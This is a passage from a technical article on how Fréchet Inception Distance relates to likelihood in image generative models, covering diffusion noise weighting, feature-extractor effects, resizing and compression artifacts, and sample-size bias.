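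Inception features aren't Gaussian, and the bound can fail badly without that assumption. Suppose a feature is 0 in 99.9% of real images and 10 in the rest, but is 0 in half of the generated images and 10 in the other half. The reverse KL on this feature is 2.8 nats and λ is about 0.1, so the formula would limit the FID to 0.55, but the actual FID is 47.

### What the bits are spent on

A model has to assign probability to the exact value of every pixel, including sensor noise and faint texture that are nearly impossible to predict. The content of an image takes few bits to specify by comparison. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so naming an image's class takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, or 0.001 bits per dimension. Predicting every pixel value better by just 0.01 bits saves nine times as much. Layout and shape take more bits than the class, but small savings across thousands of pixel values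 can offset losses there too.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) made an early measurement of this split in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They divided the code length of the CIFAR-10 model that produced their best samples into two parts. The first part, 1.78 bits per dimension, specified each image up to a small error, and the second, 1.97 bits per dimension, corrected that error. The error had a root mean square of only 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 255, so more than half of the bits described differences that people can't see.

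The exact proportion is now mainly of historical interest. Their total was 3.75 bits per dimension, against 2.50 in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, so roughly a third of the bits came from the weakness of the model, not from real detail in the images. But the newer paper describes likelihood as inherently sensitive to fine detail and exact pixel values. Esfandiari and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on images with only 5 bits per value, which discards much of this detail, can make the samples look better.

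### How diffusion models weight noise levels

Diffusion models handle coarse and fine structure at different noise levels, so one can see which levels affect each score. During training, one adds noise of random strength to a real image, and the network predicts the noise. Let s be the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. A high s means a nearly clean image, and a very negative s means almost pure noise. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, show that all the commonly used training objectives are versions of one formula:

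$$L_w = \tfrac{1}{2}\int w(s)\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\varepsilon - \varepsilon\|^2\, ds$$

ε is the added noise, ε̂ is the network's prediction of it, and w(s) is the weight given to each noise level. If w is 1 everywhere, L_w is the negative of a lower bound on the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. Objectives designed for image quality use other weights. The table compares some of these weights at two noise levels. They are calculated from Kingma and Gao's formulas and scaled to equal 1 at s = 0, where image and noise are mixed equally. At s = 10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.9 on the 0–255 pixel scale, assuming the usual scaling of pixels to between −1 and 1.

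| Training objective | Weight at s = 0 | Weight at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | 1 | 1 |
| Noise prediction, cosine schedule | 1 | 0.013 |
| v-prediction (predicting a mix of noise and image), cosine schedule | 1 | 0.007 |
| EDM | 1 | 0.002 |

The objectives used for image quality give nearly invisible noise at most about a hundredth of the weight it has in the likelihood bound.

Even when all noise levels have equal weight, low noise levels contribute more to the likelihood bound because the prediction error is larger there. The network can predict the noise almost exactly when an image is almost pure noise, but it can't tell noise from texture when the noise is fainter than the texture. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, found that the few steps closest to the clean image contribute most to the bound. Kim, Shin and colleagues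 (2021), in *Soft Truncation*, saw the same imbalance throughout training. In their setting, a common method that samples noise levels roughly according to their importance for the bound took a quarter of its samples from the lowest 0.5% of the noise timeline and half from the lowest 11%.

The high noise levels determine what the picture shows. Ho and colleagues saw large-scale features appear first during generation and details last. Faces generated from the same very noisy intermediate image shared only large-scale features, while faces generated from a less noisy one shared everything but fine detail.

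Kim and colleagues tested the effect on FID by training CIFAR-10 networks that differed in σ_min, the lowest noise level covered in training. Lowering σ_min from 0.001 to 0.00001 improved the likelihood from 3.04 to 2.97 bits per dimension but worsened FID from 7.04 to 8.29. They then used each network to remove only the strong noise, down to a standard deviation of 1, and used the same network to remove the rest in both cases. FID was 6.84 when the σ_min = 0.001 network removed the strong noise and 8.29 when the σ_min = 0.00001 network did. Since the finishing network was identical, the difference must come from the high noise levels. Kim and colleagues conclude that training on very faint noise leaves the network poorly trained on strong noise.

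Training for image quality can also be likelihood training on noisier data. Kingma and Gao prove that if the weight in L_w never decreases as the noise gets stronger, minimizing L_w amounts to maximizing the likelihood bound on noisy copies of the images, averaged over noise strengths. The noise hides fine detail, so errors in that detail count for less. The condition on the weight holds for v-prediction, but not for EDM or for noise prediction with a cosine schedule.

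### Experiments in which the two scores part

Ho and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model on the full likelihood bound and another on a simplified objective that gives less weight to low noise levels. The first model got 3.70 bits per dimension and an FID of 13.51, while the second got 3.75 bits per dimension and an FID of 3.17.

Nichol and Dhariwal repeated the comparison with better models. Their "hybrid" objective used the simplified loss to train the main predictions and the likelihood bound only to learn how much randomness each denoising step should have. Switching from the hybrid to the full bound improved likelihood but made FID much worse on both of their datasets. They also have a pair of models on 64-by-64 ImageNet images with the same likelihood, 3.57 bits per dimension. One trained on the hybrid objective for 1.5 million steps and had an FID of 19.2; the other trained on the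 full bound for 200,000 steps and had an FID of 56.7. (They computed these ImageNet FIDs from only 10,000 images, which makes all of them somewhat too high.)

*Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* replaces the weights in an existing training objective with those of the likelihood bound. In one of its CIFAR-10 comparisons, the change improved likelihood by 0.01 bits per dimension but more than doubled FID.

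Kim and colleagues did the opposite. Their method, Soft Truncation, picks a random minimum noise level for each batch of training images and ignores all noise below it, so the network trains more on strong noise. This nearly halved FID at the same likelihood.

| Source | Change in training | Dataset | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichol and Dhariwal | Hybrid objective to full bound | ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.57 → 3.53 | 19.2 → 40.1 |
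| Nichol and Dhariwal | Hybrid objective to full bound | CIFAR-10 | 3.17 → 2.94 | 3.19 → 11.47 |
| *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* | Original weights to likelihood weights | CIFAR-10 | 2.96 → 2.95 | 2.86 → 6.57 |
| Kim and colleagues | Likelihood weights to Soft Truncation | CIFAR-10 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 6.70 → 3.45 |
| Kim and colleagues | Likelihood weights to Soft Truncation | ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 3.92 → 3.90 | 12.68 → 8.42 |

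Kim and colleagues report the likelihood of what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 model as 3.03 in one table and 3.01 in another, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in these figures may mean nothing. The main point still holds, because the FIDs differ by several units.

Part of the damage to FID comes from unstable training, not from the likelihood weights themselves. In *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, these weights made the training loss fluctuate strongly. Using importance sampling to choose the noise levels cut the variance of the CIFAR-10 loss from 98 to 0.07. On 32-by-32 ImageNet images, one model's FID rose from 8.34 to 17.75 with likelihood weights alone, but only to 11.15 when importance sampling was added. Importance sampling also improved the likelihood, from 3.91 to 3.86.

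The same paper reports no obvious difference in visual quality among its samples, despite the differences in FID. If so, at least some of these FID gaps exaggerate the difference a viewer would notice. The paper supports this with example images, not a controlled test with human judges.

The merged models of Esfandiari and colleagues show most clearly which noise levels affect each score. Their switching points can be converted into noise strengths using the noise schedule, again assuming pixels scaled to between −1 and 1. At a switching point of 0.3, VDM, the model trained for likelihood, handled only noise with a standard deviation below about 4.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. The merged model still matched VDM's likelihood on CIFAR-10, while its FID stayed at EDM's level, so the entire difference in likelihood between the two models came from faint noise. At a switching point of 0.7, VDM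 handled all noise up to a standard deviation of about 370, and FID had more than tripled.

Even the first steps of generation affect FID. Used alone, VDM starts when the noise already has about twelve times the weight of the image, whereas EDM starts from even stronger noise. On the ImageNet images, using EDM for only these extra opening steps lowered FID from 9.85 to 7.11, while the likelihood stayed at 3.72.

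However, a model trained for likelihood can also be the better one for FID at some visible noise levels. The best ImageNet FID, which beat EDM's own, came from letting VDM handle noise up to a standard deviation of about 40.

### Models that improve both

Several methods improve likelihood and FID together. *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence* (2026) adds a term to the training of flow matching models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. On CIFAR-10, likelihood improved from 2.99 to 2.85 bits per dimension and FID from 6.35 to 5.62. *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports an improvement from 3.28 to 3.11 on its own likelihood measure and from 3.15 to 3.12 in FID. Nichol and Dhariwal found that both scores improve when they use more computing power with the same hybrid objective.

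A perfect model would have both the best possible likelihood and an FID of zero. The two goals conflict in practice when a network of limited size, trained for a limited time, has to compromise between accuracy at faint noise and accuracy at strong noise. A larger network or a better training method can reduce the errors at both ends. Esfandiari and colleagues get a similar benefit by using a separate network for each end.

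A training method can also improve both scores at first, then improve likelihood while worsening FID. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* trains networks to match the higher derivatives of the log-density as well as its slope. Adding second derivatives improved one CIFAR-10 model's likelihood from 3.66 to 3.44 bits per dimension and its FID from 2.42 to 2.37. Adding third derivatives improved the likelihood further, to 3.38, but worsened FID to 2.95.

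Even when both scores improve, the size of one gain is a poor predictor of the size of the other. In *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models*, a likelihood gain of 0.17 bits per dimension, or more than 500 bits per image, came with an FID improvement of only 0.03. In *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence*, a slightly smaller likelihood gain came with a much larger FID improvement of 0.73.

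## How does FID depend on the network that extracts the features?

FID compares images only through the 2,048 features that Inception computes for each one, so the effect of a change in the images depends on how much it alters those features. A change that alters them strongly moves FID a lot, even if it is hard to see and lowers the log-likelihood by very few bits.

### What a classifier's features respond to

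Inception was trained only to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This training pushes apart the features of images from different classes, and the network can discard information that doesn't help separate them. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, point out that the features used for FID are a single linear step away from the class scores. When they computed FID from the class scores instead, for many snapshots of the same type of generator, the results correlated almost perfectly with ordinary FID. Comparing Inception features is therefore close to comparing ImageNet classifications.

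Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* that training for recognition also encourages a network to ignore variations in texture and sharpness, which people are sensitive to. The last pooling layer discards much of the information about where things are in the picture, because it averages each feature over an 8-by-8 grid of positions.

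However, training makes a network insensitive only to variation that is common in its training photographs, so unusual changes can still alter the features strongly. *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2023) altered 50,000 ImageNet photographs in four ways and computed the Fréchet distance to the originals with several extractors. Some were trained networks, including Inception and SwAV, which learns from images without class labels. Others were untrained networks with random weights. The table covers the strongest level of each change. The extractors' units differ, so each distance is given as a percentage of the largest in its row. "Class contamination" replaces 75% of the photographs with images from other datasets.

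| Extractor | Blur | Noise | Colour changes | Class contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, trained | 45% | 46% | 31% | 100% |
| SwAV, trained | 61% | 19% | 42% | 100% |
| VGG, random weights | 19% | 2% | 100% | 4% |
| ViT, random weights | 0.5% | 0.02% | 100% | 9% |

The trained networks respond most to what the images depict, and the random ones to colour. Lee and colleagues consider the noise less noticeable than the blur or the colour changes, yet it moves the trained Inception features about as much as the blur does. (They judged this from example images, not from a test with viewers.)

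On datasets unlike ImageNet, the features can depend on parts of the picture outside its main subject. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the statistics of 49,999 images from a generator trained on FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs. They then added one more image and traced its effect on FID back to regions of that image. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception assigned the portraits to classes such as "bow tie", "seat belt" and "mortarboard". The regions with the most influence on FID were usually where those objects would be, outside the face. For pictures of cats, which do have ImageNet classes, the influential regions overlapped the animal much more. As a check, adding noise to the more influential half of the pixels raised FID more than adding it to the other half.

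### Choosing images to match ImageNet classes

If FID depends so heavily on classes, it should be possible to lower it by changing how often each class occurs, without improving any image. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried this with StyleGAN2, which they trained separately on five datasets. They counted how many of 50,000 real images Inception assigned to each class, then discarded any generated image whose class had already reached that count. This lowered FID by 8% to 11%.

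A second experiment matched the features more fully:

1. Generate 250,000 images and compute their Inception features.
2. Give every image a weight, starting with equal weights.
3. Adjust the weights step by step to minimize the FID between the real images and the weighted generated ones.
4. Draw 50,000 images from the 250,000, using the weights as probabilities, and compute their FID. The same image can be drawn more than once.

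They also computed the Fréchet distance of the selected images with other extractors, including ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, and CLIP, which wasn't trained on ImageNet. (The dog dataset is small, so they used only 25,000 candidate images there.)

| Dataset | FID, random images | FID, selected images | Change in FID | Change with ResNet-50 | Change with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits (FFHQ) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −37% | −4% |
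| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −42% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −33% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −38% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −17% | −5% |

The selected images looked no better, although a 60% drop in FID would normally count as a breakthrough. The portraits with the highest weights and those with the lowest contained realistic faces and obvious faults in roughly equal proportions. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues relied on their own inspection and on the other extractors, not on human raters, so a small real improvement is possible.

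KID fell even more, by 87% to 96%, although the procedure didn't target it. So did a variant of KID whose kernel responds to every moment of the feature distribution, not just the first three. Replacing FID's Gaussian formula therefore doesn't help here, because the weakness is in the Inception features.

StyleGAN2 has no likelihood, but we can calculate how such a selection would change the likelihoods of a model that has them. Let w(x) be the weight of image x, scaled so that the weights average 1 over the model's output. Selection turns the model p(x) into w(x)p(x), so the log-likelihood of an image changes by log w(x). If no image becomes more than ten times as likely, or less than a tenth as likely, the change is at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, that is 0.00002 bits per dimension. The factor of ten is an assumption, but a factor of 1,000 would only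 triple the limit. FID could therefore fall by two thirds with no visible change in the reported likelihood.

A generator can also match ImageNet classes by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator contains a network already trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared its portraits with those of StyleGAN2 when the two models had roughly equal FID and recall. The Projected FastGAN faces had many more distortions, and their Fréchet distance was significantly worse with CLIP features. An earlier study with human raters had also found Projected FastGAN's portraits lower in quality and less varied. Its generator probably learns to match ImageNet classes through the pretrained discriminator.

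Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for tracking a training run. They also say that improvements in FID from small changes in settings generally accompany better images, citing the experience of people who have trained over 10,000 models. They consider FID riskiest for comparing different architectures or training methods.

### Resizing, compression and copies of the network

FID also depends on which software library the network comes from. TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main libraries for neural networks, supply versions of Inception-v3 with different weights. For the same StyleGAN2 portrait generator, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got an FID of 5.30 with the TensorFlow version and 3.69 with the PyTorch version. Repeating either measurement with new random seeds gave a standard deviation of only about 0.05.

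Resizing is another source of error. To shrink an image properly, software must first blur it, and the blur must be wider the more the image shrinks. Otherwise fine detail turns into false patterns, known as aliasing. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the common TensorFlow and PyTorch implementations of FID did not adjust the blur, whereas the image library PIL did. They shrank portraits from 1,024 to 299 pixels across with five methods and computed three FIDs for each:

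| Resizing method | Real portraits against the same portraits resized with PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2 against real portraits resized with PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2 against real portraits, same method for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| No blur at all | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

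The middle column shows scores when someone downloads precomputed statistics for the real images and resizes the generated ones with different software. The same generator can then score 2.98 or 7.45. Resizing both sets with the same method removes most of the discrepancy, but the model that scores best can still depend on whether that method is proper or aliased. Two further tests showed this, one on checkpoints of an image-translation model and one on variants of StyleGAN2.

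Parmar and colleagues released Clean FID to standardize image resizing. Clean FID and ordinary FID ranked 56 pairs differently on NotImageNet32. Aliasing can't explain this, because those images have to be enlarged for Inception, not shrunk. Clean FID also uses bicubic instead of bilinear interpolation, which does affect enlarged images.

Compression has even larger effects. Saving real 256-by-256-pixel portraits as JPEGs at quality 75, PIL's default, gave an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, although the two versions look practically identical. By comparison, StyleGAN2's generated portraits have an FID of about 3. Compression can also improve the score. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches that were already JPEGs. Its FID was 4.00 when they saved its images without loss and 3.48 when they saved them as JPEGs at quality 87, because the compression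 added artifacts that the training images also had. Compressing any model's output this way would leave the model's likelihood unchanged.

### Are the features Gaussian, and does it matter?

Betzalel and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption on five image collections. If feature vectors are Gaussian, their projections onto any line are Gaussian too, so the researchers projected the features onto 1,000 random lines, applied a standard normality test to each projection, and averaged the p-values. A low p-value means that Gaussian data would rarely deviate this much from a normal distribution.

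| Images | Mean p-value, Inception | Mean p-value, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹² | 0.02 |
| Dogs | 1 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.19 |
| Celebrity faces | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.07 |
| ImageNet | 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹ | 0.09 |
| NotImageNet32 | 0.005 | 0.13 |

Inception features fail the test for normality on every collection. The result for wild animals may be so extreme because ImageNet has separate classes for many of the species, which would split the features into clusters. CLIP does better, but its features aren't Gaussian either. If they were, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. A p-value depends on the number of images as well as the size of the deviation, so comparing the two networks within a row is safer than comparing different rows.

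Betzalel and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian to the features of real wild-animal photographs and looked at the generated animals with the lowest probability under it. Many of these images looked faulty when the features came from CLIP, while most looked fine when they came from Inception. This favours CLIP, though only on a small number of images. They didn't include a CLIP-based FID when they compared scores with KL, so they didn't test whether it would agree better with likelihood than the Inception-based FID does.

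Even when the features aren't Gaussian, a high FID from unlimited images always reflects a real difference in the features. This follows from Gelbrich's bound, which appeared in the proof above. But a low FID doesn't guarantee that the features agree, as the earlier example of a feature that equals either 3 or 7 showed.

The *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with two features, comparing a round Gaussian with a mixture of four equally likely clusters. As the clusters move apart, they can shrink just enough to keep the mixture's mean and covariance equal to the Gaussian's. The Fréchet distance then stays at zero, even when the clusters have shrunk to four separate points.

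*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) shows that for every feature distribution that varies at all, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. A Gaussian with that mean and covariance is one example, unless the original distribution is itself Gaussian, in which case one can construct a non-Gaussian distribution that matches both.

Chen also did this with pixels, starting from noise and adjusting 512 images until their Inception means and covariances were close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 other ImageNet photographs. (Both values are high because the sets are so small.) The comparison somewhat favors the noise images because they were fitted to that particular reference set, including its chance irregularities. A normal generator wouldn't produce such images, but they show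 that a good FID doesn't guarantee realistic images.

The Gaussian formula explains how FID can miss a difference between models. FID can also rank two models wrongly if it misses more of one model's faults than of the other's. But the formula doesn't explain why FID jumps when the images hardly change. Apart from sampling error, such a jump must come from a change in the features.

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, replaced both the features and the formula. Their score, CMMD, applies a kernel distance like KID's to CLIP features, but with a Gaussian kernel that is sensitive to all moments. *M3-Score* (2026) reports that in their tests FID disagreed with human ratings, missed gradual improvements in images, and even improved under some distortions, while CMMD behaved consistently. The church photographs help explain how a distortion can improve FID, which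 falls whenever the distortion happens to bring the generated means and covariances closer to the real ones. Since CMMD changes two things, its success doesn't show which helped. The experiment with selected StyleGAN2 images suggests that the new features matter more, because there a kernel sensitive to all moments failed as badly as FID.

### One direction out of 2,048

FID adds up differences over 2,048 features. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, found that a single direction in feature space, meaning a weighted combination of those features, can account for a large part of the total. A small change in the images may therefore have a large effect on FID.

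Their method goes back to the heaps of sand, where FID is the average squared distance that the grains travel. The cheapest way to turn the real Gaussian into the generated one moves the grain at x to

$$T(x) = \mu_g + A(x-\mu_r), \qquad A = \Sigma_r^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\Sigma_g\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_r^{-1/2}$$

The contribution of a direction w, a vector of length 1, is the part of this movement that runs along w:

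$$FD(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w^{\mathsf T}(x-T(x)))^2\big] = \big(w^{\mathsf T}(\mu_r-\mu_g)\big)^2 + w^{\mathsf T}(I-A)\,\Sigma_r\,(I-A)\,w$$

where I is the identity matrix. The first term comes from the difference in means and the second from the difference in covariances. Over any complete set of perpendicular directions, the contributions add up exactly to the FID.

The earlier example, in which two features are correlated only in the generated images, illustrates this. The generated images vary too much along the direction in which both features rise together, which contributes 0.14 of the total FID of 0.61. They vary too little along the direction in which one feature rises as the other falls, which contributes the remaining 0.47.

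Lee and Kim applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. They gave it 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and used the photographs as the reference set. With 50 denoising steps, the FID was 14.6. The direction that contributed most accounted for 24.0% of the FID, about 490 times an equal share, and the next two accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%.

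To interpret the first direction, they used CLIP to sort the photographs by 24 concepts, such as brightness or the presence of animals, and found each concept's direction in Inception's feature space. The first direction corresponded mainly to simplicity of composition, ranging from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject, and the generated images lay too far towards the simple end. This label is approximate, since the simplicity direction alone accounts for only 10.9% of the FID. With DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels, the largest direction also corresponded mainly to simplicity and accounted for 14.0% of the distance.

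They then varied the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50. More steps reduce numerical errors, and they raised the images' ImageReward, an automatic score trained on human preferences. But FID got worse, and the first direction accounted for 0.66 of each point of the increase. The gap between the generated and real averages along this direction grew from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations. (With portraits as the reference set, more steps improved FID instead.)

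The two-thirds figure is a share of the net change. For every point of increase in FID, contributions from the 440 or so largest directions rose by a total of 1.62 points, and those from the remaining directions fell by 0.62. The first direction therefore accounts for about 40% of the gross increase, still a large share for one direction.

Because FID squares distances, a small change along one feature direction can move the whole score, and it matters most where the model is already furthest from the reference set. The difference in means accounts for about 85% of the first direction's contribution, which implies a gap of about 1.7 in feature units. Widening that gap by 0.1 adds 0.36 to the FID, while the same shift along a direction where the means already agree adds only 0.01.

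The loss of likelihood can be tiny by comparison. If the feature along this direction is Gaussian, with the same spread in both sets, a gap of d standard deviations corresponds to a KL divergence of d²/2 nats. Widening the gap from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations raises the divergence from 0.24 to 0.34 bits. If an otherwise perfect model produced simple compositions more often, this extra 0.1 bits per image would be the entire loss of likelihood, while the same drift raises FID by about 0.9 points. For images of 512 by 512 pixels, 0.1 bits per image is about 0.0000001 bits per dimension, far too little to appear in any published figure.

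The higher FID here correctly reflects that the generated images have become less like COCO, but it doesn't show that they look worse. Lee and Kim studied only one image generator, so FID may be more evenly spread in other models.

### Do other feature extractors solve the problem?

Lucic and colleagues reported that using a different network changes FID values but hardly affects the ranking of models. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude from their tests with CLIP that the ranking is probably this stable only among ImageNet classifiers.

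Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) made the largest early comparison in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They collected human judgements of realism for images from 41 models and compared these judgements with 17 scores and nine extractors. People found the images of diffusion models more realistic than FID suggested. The features an extractor represented depended strongly on how it was trained, and they recommended a large version of DINOv2 as a replacement for Inception.

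Later evidence is less clear. Jia and colleagues compared several scores with human preference ratings from HPDv3, which covers nine generators and a set of real images. The rank correlation with the ratings was 0.78 for the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features, 0.65 for ordinary FID, 0.53 for CMMD and 0.49 for the Fréchet distance with CLIP features. CLIP features thus did worse than the Inception features used in ordinary FID. CMMD also uses CLIP features, but with a different formula, and it scored about the same as the CLIP-based Fréchet distance. This again suggests that the choice of features matters more than the formula.

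With only ten items to rank, these differences are uncertain. On a second collection, AGIQA, which has six generators, Jia and colleagues list correlations of 0.77 for FID and 0.66 for DINOv2. But the correlations computed from the individual scores and ratings in the same table are only 0.26 and 0.31, so this collection is weak evidence for either extractor. Perfect agreement isn't to be expected anyway, because such ratings judge images one at a time, whereas a Fréchet distance also reflects the variety of the whole set.

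A new extractor also has limits. *M3-Score* notes, in discussing X-rays and other medical scans, that CLIP was trained mostly on ordinary photographs. CLIP may therefore suit such scans no better than Inception does. Chen constructed sets with a misleadingly good Fréchet distance in DINO features too, because the formula still compares only means and covariances. The modest disagreement that Yan and colleagues found between likelihood and Fréchet distance arose with DINOv2 features.

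Medical researchers often replace Inception with networks trained on images from their own field. Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *HistoFID*, compared Inception with five networks trained on tissue images, using microscope images of breast tissue. They first split one collection into two halves of 25,000 images and computed the Fréchet distance between the halves as a baseline for each network. For the same images, the baseline ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 depending on the network. To make the networks comparable, they divided each later distance by that network's baseline.

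Even then, the networks disagreed about how much two collections from different sources differ. Three of them, including Inception, put the distance at 16 to 17 times the baseline, and the other three at 7 to 8 times. Bhat and colleagues also compared two generators of tissue images, PixCell and CytoSyn, with real images:

| Feature extractor | PixCell, multiple of baseline | CytoSyn, multiple of baseline | Closer to real images |
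|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.96 | 2.14 | PixCell |
| Phikon-v2 | 2.97 | 2.89 | CytoSyn |
| CONCH | 2.52 | 1.42 | CytoSyn |
| UNI2-h | 1.76 | 1.52 | CytoSyn |
| Virchow2 | 1.65 | 1.49 | CytoSyn |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1.59 | 1.44 | CytoSyn |

All five specialized networks favour CytoSyn, but Inception gives the opposite ranking. The size of CytoSyn's lead depends on the network, and is 3% with Phikon-v2 and 44% with CONCH. Both of these networks belong to the same group of three as Inception, so the table doesn't support Bhat and colleagues' claim that a network's group also determines which generator scores better. The paper gives no error bars, so the narrow margins for Inception and Phikon-v2 could be due to chance.

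Two pathologists ranked versions of real tissue images, altered in staining, focus or compression, by similarity to the original. Their rankings correlated at 0.95 or 0.96 with those of each of the three networks tested, including Inception. The pathologists did not compare PixCell with CytoSyn, so nobody knows whether Inception or the specialized networks ranked the two generators correctly.

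## How does FID depend on the number of images?

A model's true FID depends on the means and covariances of everything it can produce, but researchers estimate these from a limited number of images, usually 50,000. The resulting plug-in FID varies from one set of generated images to the next (variance), and its average over many such sets is higher than the true value (bias). The bias is usually much larger than the random variation. Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal it, because every repetition is too high by nearly the same amount.

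Comparing real images with other real images makes the bias visible. Bińkowski and colleagues computed the FID between the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which should be close to zero because both come from the same source. With 10,000 images, it was still about 8.1. In similar comparisons with 25,000 images, the FID was 2.49 for photographs of bedrooms and 2.25 for celebrity portraits.

### Why noise adds distance

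Even if a model matches the real images perfectly, a feature with a standard deviation of 1 might have a standard deviation of 1.01 or 0.99 in a sample of generated images. FID squares the difference from the real value, so either error adds 0.0001. Errors in opposite directions therefore add up across all the means and covariances instead of cancelling.

We can calculate the total for Gaussian features. Suppose the real and generated features both have d uncorrelated components with mean 0 and variance 1, and that we know the real statistics exactly but estimate the generated ones from n images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general calculation that includes this one as a special case.

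1. The sample covariance matrix is I + H, where I is the identity matrix and H contains the sampling errors. These errors average zero. Their variance is about 2/n on the diagonal of H and 1/n elsewhere.
2. Let h₁, …, h_d be the eigenvalues of H. The covariance part of the FID is then the sum of (√(1 + hᵢ) − 1)². For small errors, √(1 + h) − 1 is about h/2, so the sum is about a quarter of the sum of the hᵢ².
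3. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all entries of H. On average, that is 2/n for each of the d diagonal entries and 1/n for each of the d(d − 1) others, or d(d + 1)/n in total.
4. Each of the d sample means has an average squared error of 1/n, which adds d/n.

The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{plug-in FID}] \;\approx\; \frac{d(d+1)}{4n} + \frac{d}{n}$$

With 2,048 features and 50,000 images, the covariances add 20.98 to the FID and the means add 0.04, so a perfect model would score about 21 instead of 0. Repeated measurements would not reveal this bias, because their standard deviation would be only about 0.02. If the real statistics also came from a sample of 50,000 images, the bias would double to 42.

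We can check the formula against a simulation by Chen and colleagues, which used 5,000 Gaussian features and 100,000 samples, with a true distance of 5. The plug-in estimate averaged 37.86, a bias of 32.9. The formula gives a bias of 32.7 when scaled to the variances they used.

### Why the bias is smaller for Inception features

On ImageNet, the measured bias at 50,000 images is about 0.6, far below the 21 calculated above. That calculation assumed that the features vary equally in all directions, but in Inception's feature space most directions have little variance.

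To see the effect, choose perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated, with variances λ₁, …, λ_d. If the real and generated features have the same covariance, averaging the leading terms of Chen and colleagues' expansion gives

$$\text{bias} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{3}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i + \sum_{i<j}\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}\right]$$

When all variances equal 1, this reduces to the earlier formula. The second sum matters most because it has a term for each of the 2.1 million pairs of directions. Each term is less than the smaller of the pair's two variances, so a direction with little variance adds little to the bias, even when paired with a direction that varies a lot.

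For example, suppose that 200 of the 2,048 directions have a variance of 1 and the rest have a variance of 0.01. The bias at 50,000 images is then 0.45, about a fiftieth of what it would be if all the variances were 1.

Lee and Kim's results for Stable Diffusion suggest that the real variances differ greatly between directions. The gap they measured along the direction that contributed most to FID implies a variance of about 6 in that direction. If every direction varied that much, the bias at 50,000 images would be over 100.

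### Why the bias depends on the model

The bias depends on the covariance of the generated features, which differs between models, so it can raise some scores more than others and change the rankings.

Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case in which this reverses a ranking. They simulated 2,048 features by drawing normally distributed values and setting the negative ones to zero, which resembles real Inception features fairly well. They then compared two artificial models with an artificial reference distribution whose exact statistics they could compute:

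| | FID of model 1 | FID of model 2 | Lower FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1123.0 | 1114.8 | Model 2 |
| 100,000 samples | 1128.0 | 1126.4 | Model 2 |
| 50,000 samples | 1133.7 | 1136.2 | Model 1 |

At 50,000 samples, the ranking was wrong in all 100 trials. The standard deviations were only 0.2 and 0.5, so anyone who repeated the measurement would have become more confident in the wrong ranking.

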